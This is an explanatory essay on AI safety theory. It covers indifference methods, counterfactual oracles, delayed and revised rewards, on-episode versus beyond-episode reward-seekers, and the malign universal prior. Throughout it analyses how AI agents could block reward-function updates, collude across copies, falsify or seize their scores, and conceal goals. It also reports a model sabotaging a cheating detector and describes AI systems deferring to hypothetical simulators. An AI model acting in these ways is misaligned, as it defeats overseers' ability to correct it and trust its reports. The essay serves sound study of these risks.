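The counterfactual oracle is one of a family of techniques called indifference methods, which Armstrong had been developing since 2010. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) explains them with the example of a robot at a concert. The robot hands out "18 and over" wristbands at the door and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. Because it earns reward for serving people with wristbands, it gives everybody a wristband.

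One remedy is to base the reward for a drink on whether the customer *would* have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. The robot can't change this by handing out wristbands, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. The remedy requires a sensible default policy, which in this case is to check every ID. It also doesn't help designers who want people's actual decisions to control the robot, because the reward depends on what would have happened under the default policy.

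Another remedy uses the random checks that staff make on 1 per cent of customers. The robot earns reward for correctly serving or refusing a drink only if staff check that customer. It can't tell in advance whom they will check, so it does best to treat every customer as if staff will check them.

Both the robot and the oracle behave as if an unlikely event were certain, although neither has a false belief. The paper proves more generally that if an agent can't affect the probability of an event, and its reward is constant whenever that event happens, it acts exactly as it would if it thought the event impossible. For example, the counterfactual oracle answers as if nobody will read its answer, even when it knows that somebody almost certainly will.

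Indifference methods can also remove an agent's reason to block a change to its reward function, such as the update for the robot that locked out the staff. Suppose the robot expects to earn *V*<sub>old</sub> from now on under its current reward function and *V*<sub>new</sub> under the replacement. At the moment of the change, the designers give it a correction of

$$C=V_{\text{old}}-V_{\text{new}}$$

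If *V*<sub>old</sub> is 10 and *V*<sub>new</sub> is 4, the correction is 6. The robot then expects a total of 10 whether or not the update happens, so it has no reason to block it. Once it has received the correction, it can gain more only by pursuing the new goal.

The agent has no reason to protect the update either. According to the paper, the arrangement isn't stable, because an agent that deleted the correction from its own program wouldn't expect to gain or lose anything. The paper expresses the hope that later work will produce agents that actively help people correct them.

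### Two oracles and one bank

Suppose two newspapers use copies of the same counterfactual oracle, and each paper has its own 1 per cent chance of an erasure. When an erasure hides one copy's answer, the other paper usually still prints its copy's answer, which can ruin the bank. A copy's average score when its own answer goes unread is then:

| | Other copy says "survive" | Other copy says "fail" |
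|---|---|---|
| This copy says "survive" | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| This copy says "fail" | 0.1 | 0.991 |

If the copies treat their choices as linked, they compare 0.9 for both saying "survive" with 0.991 for both saying "fail", so they say "fail" and the bank collapses. The incentive to make the prediction come true has returned even though each copy wants only its own reward in its own episode, as the design requires.

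A CDT oracle that expects its copy to say "survive" will say "survive" too. But if it expects "fail", it does better by saying "fail", so CDT doesn't rule out the bad outcome. Oracles that learned from each other's published answers could reach that outcome by accident.

The newspapers could prevent this by using the same random event, so that an erasure hides both answers at once, but they would have to know about each other's oracles and agree to do it. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn about asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle may anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

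*Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes oracles that recognise their predictions as evidence about things they don't cause, and choose the prediction that suggests a better outcome. It argues that the safest oracle would ignore both the causal and the non-causal effects of its answers. But such an oracle is unlikely to arise by default, and nobody knows how to make training more likely to produce one.

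In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. A commenter on the announcement, *Contest*, suggested that users promise that, a week after any erasure, they would write the most useful message they could to their past selves. They would then ask the oracle to predict that message. The commenter warned that if a hostile AI took over during that week, it could write the message, and the oracle would deliver it to people in the world without an erasure. If the people writing the message had used oracles too, the hostile AI's message could come from years in the future.

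To do this, the hostile AI would have to accept a loss in its own world for the sake of a world where the random event went the other way. Some decision theories recommend this and others don't. The commenters also found a partial fix. After an erasure, users of an oracle that looks *N* days ahead should use no oracles for *N* days, so that messages can't pass from one oracle to the next. A hostile AI that arose within those *N* days could still send its message back once.

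### Scores that arrive or change later

Evaluators may learn long after scoring a piece of work that it was bad. A developer could give the agent a provisional reward immediately, revise it as information comes in, and train on the revised reward. This should make cheating less attractive. In the earlier example, honesty earned 1, undetected cheating 1.5 and detected cheating −10. If the evaluator catches 2 per cent of cheating when it first scores the work, cheating earns 1.27 on average. If audits over the next year raise the detection rate to 6 per cent, the average falls to 0.81, which is less than honesty earns.

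However, an agent that wants the final score has a reason to care about the whole year. It might try to influence the auditors or take control of the computer that stores the scores. Shah was somewhat reassured that rewards currently depend on only a short period, but revisions make that period longer. MONA would remove this incentive, but only by ignoring what later events reveal.

It is unclear how often training would reinforce such a plan. The agent would have to find it, by chance or by reasoning, and the developer would have to train on the falsified score without noticing that it was false. An agent that had never falsified a score might still plan to do so if it already wanted reward and understood how scores were revised.

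### One episode or every copy?

The reward for today's episode can arrive next year. An on-episode reward-seeker wants only the reward that will reinforce what it is doing now, whenever that reward arrives. A beyond-episode reward-seeker also wants reward for other episodes, perhaps the episodes of every instance that shares its weights.

Beyond-episode reward-seekers are probably more dangerous than on-episode ones. An on-episode reward-seeker loses nothing if its developer withdraws the model tomorrow, so it has little reason to hide its motives in a test that rewards frankness. A beyond-episode reward-seeker would in practice be a schemer whose long-term goal is reward. It would want the model to stay in use, and its instances would have a reason to help each other even if they didn't treat their choices as linked.

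Ordinary RL reinforces an act according to the reward in its own episode, so it can select against beyond-episode goals when episodes affect one another. Suppose a model has cheated on a coding task, and in a separate episode it gets a reward of 1 for admitting this and 0 for denying it. It expects an admission to lead the developers to fix the flaw it exploited, which would reduce later instances' reward by 0.5 in each of ten episodes. An on-episode reward-seeker admits the cheating to get the reward of 1. A beyond-episode reward-seeker denies it so that later instances don't lose a total of 5 points. Training then reinforces admission, because those 5 points are assigned to other episodes and reinforce whatever the model did there.

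This pressure disappears if episodes don't interact. Both kinds of reward-seeker would then usually do the same thing and earn the same reward, so a model that began with beyond-episode goals could keep them. It might well begin with them, because in pretraining text an AI's name usually refers to the model rather than to a particular conversation, and developers train models to have a consistent character across conversations. If such a model learned to seek reward for "itself", that could mean reward for all its instances.

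A more capable beyond-episode reward-seeker might recognise what training was doing and act like an on-episode one until it had more freedom. Developers' tests could favour this, because developers release the models that pass, and a beyond-episode reward-seeker has more reason to try to pass. But thinking about other episodes takes effort that isn't rewarded in the current one, and a model that conceals its goals will sometimes make mistakes that reduce its reward. The two kinds of reward-seeker differ only slightly in what they count as themselves, so it might be easier for training to change the goal than to teach the model to hide it. For the same reason, the goal could drift back after release, for instance through notes that instances leave for each other.

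These arguments are about tendencies, not results. The Anthropic model's sabotage of a cheating detector is weak evidence for beyond-episode goals, because the detector wouldn't have affected its reward in that episode, but researchers had set up its training so that it would learn to cheat. On balance, the arguments favour on-episode goals where training episodes interact and models are still poor at hiding their aims. They give much less reason to expect such goals in a capable model whose training episodes are all isolated.

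### Who is paying?

An agent may also be uncertain whether its rewards come from the people who seem to be training it. Christiano raised an extreme version of this in his work on the universal prior, a mathematical ideal for predicting any sequence of data. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight:

$$P(x)\propto\sum_{p\text{ outputs }x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

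Here *x* is the data and *ℓ(p)* is the length of program *p* in bits. A program that is ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight, regardless of how long either takes to run.

Mark Xu sets out Christiano's argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Suppose you use the prior to predict what a person will type next. One program that fits the data simulates our universe and reads off the typing. Another simulates a different, simpler universe, whose inhabitants have evolved, studied physics and begun to simulate ours. If those inhabitants realise that their behaviour affects predictions elsewhere, they can predict accurately until their program has a lot of weight, and then change a prediction to influence an important decision. Nobody has to write this change into the program, so it doesn't make the program longer.

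The definition of the prior determines the weights, but the share of the weight that such inhabitants would control is a guess. Xu estimates that specifying a universe with inhabitants like these takes between 10 and 1,000 bytes, based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, which programmers have written in as few as 6 bytes. Describing the circumstances of an important decision might take a million bytes, so he thinks specifying a simple universe would add little to the total.

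The inhabitants would also have to control whatever part of their universe the program reads out, without being able to see which part. Xu replies that they could try many likely places at once. The ordinary explanation is complicated too, since a program that simulates our universe has to pick out one keyboard on one planet.

*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* uses a story instead of mathematics. Humanity asks an honest oracle which decision its president will look back on with approval, going to war with some aliens or surrendering to them. The oracle expects that humanity would win the war. But it also reasons that simulating such a decisive moment takes few resources, so it is probably in a simulation, and that the simulators' values are probably closer to the aliens'. In that case, the simulators will show it an approving president only if it recommends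 surrender. The oracle therefore recommends surrender, and humanity gives up its territory in the real world.

For a reward-seeker, the calculation is simple. Let *s* be its credence that it is in a simulation, *G* the extra reward it would get there for the act the simulators favour, and *L* the reward it would lose by that act if it is outside. The favoured act has the higher expected reward when

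$$sG>(1-s)L,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad s>\frac{L}{G+L}$$

If the stakes are equal, the agent's credence *s* that it is in a simulation has to be above a half for the act to be worthwhile. If the simulators offer 1,000 times the reward the agent would lose by acting outside a simulation, a credence of about 0.1 per cent is enough. Experience may never change that credence, as with the robot that learned its goal from a display.

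### Caps, rivals and other priors

Capping the reward limits *G*. If total reward must lie between 0 and 1, and the favoured act would lose 0.7 of reward outside a simulation, the agent will choose that act only if *s* is above 0.7/1.7, or about 41 per cent. The cap would protect an agent that thinks it is probably not in a simulation, but not the oracle in the story, whose credence was high because it expected simulations to outnumber real cases.

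Different simulators might also want opposite things. Suppose that, if the agent is in a simulation, there is a probability *q* that the simulators reward the act and a probability 1 − *q* that they offer the same amount for refusing. The condition becomes

$$s(2q-1)G>(1-s)L$$

At *q* = 0.5 the two offers cancel and the agent can ignore them. But if *G* is 1,000 and *L* is 1, a *q* of 0.51 can tempt an agent whose credence is above about 4.8 per cent. Xu doubts that the offers would cancel exactly, since the weights fall so quickly with length that one simple universe might outweigh the rest. A hundred equal rivals could also agree that each would try with a 1 per cent chance and leave the others alone.

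They would have to reach this agreement without communicating, by each working out what the others would do. This is called acausal trade, and it might also be useful to people. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) looks for fallback ways to give a superintelligent AI acceptable values if the best methods are too hard to carry out in time. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, described the approach as a creative use of acausal trade. As a different last resort, Christiano has suggested using the universal prior to choose the goal that will control the future. By his own argument, simulated civilisations would compete to influence that choice, and Xu thinks that if they traded with each other, the result might include some fraction of human values. Both proposals are speculative.

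The speed prior might give simulators less weight because it also penalises programs that take a long time to run, and a universe has to run for a very long time before anyone in it can simulate ours. Xu isn't convinced that this is enough, because some universes may produce fast-thinking inhabitants, and Evan Hubinger has argued that even very fast programs could be malign. Designers could also use precise historical data to choose the version of the prior, so that simulators would have to reproduce that history to know which version to target. This works only if reproducing the history takes a lot of computation for all of them.

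In a review posted under Xu's article, Vanessa Kosoy argues that the danger extends beyond the universal prior and could arise in any sufficiently powerful AI that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses are directly about its own actions and observations. She imagines wizards who summon a godlike being with no memories to save their world. The being soon understands that world's physics, but the physics doesn't explain why it is the summoned being and not a milkmaid. A simulation centred on the being would explain this, so it decides to serve the simulators. Kosoy presents the argument informally and leaves the formal analysis for later.

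Another commenter replied that people don't behave this way. No argument about simulations would persuade him to stab his family, because he cares about the people in front of him. He suggested building an AI that halts when its motives conflict. Kosoy answered that such an AI would always be halting if tiny conflicts counted. If they didn't, she said, the simulation hypothesis could still prevail because it would explain so much more. She also pointed out that people sometimes act against their ordinary feelings because they believe in heaven and hell.

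### An agent that cares about the world outside

The oracle in the alien story reports what it is most likely to observe, and *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* identifies this as the main mistake. If there are a million short simulations for every real decision, but the real decision affects ten billion times as much as each simulated one, an agent that cares about the consequences would weigh the real case about 10,000 times as heavily as all the simulations together, even though it is almost certain that it is in a simulation. The post's author thinks there is a decent chance that he is in a simulation that will end with a message of thanks in the sky, but he wouldn't bet $100 on seeing the message, because money would be worthless to him if the simulation was about to end.

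A reward-seeker doesn't have this protection, because it values a unit of reward equally wherever the reward occurs. An agent that is still learning what to value may not have it either. If it learns from human feedback, simulators could supply feedback from imitation humans who want what the simulators want, and the agent would have to decide whose values it was meant to learn. Its designers could tell it to ignore the possibility of simulation while it learns, but nobody knows how to specify in general which hypotheses it should ignore.

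According to the post, probably none of this matters in practice, at least in the medium term. Nobody can compute the universal prior, and an oracle's advice can go wrong for much more ordinary reasons. Christiano has applied roughly the same argument to neural networks, reasoning that they also favour some explanations over others before seeing any data. It is still conjecture that a trained network would ever give simulators enough weight to change what it does.
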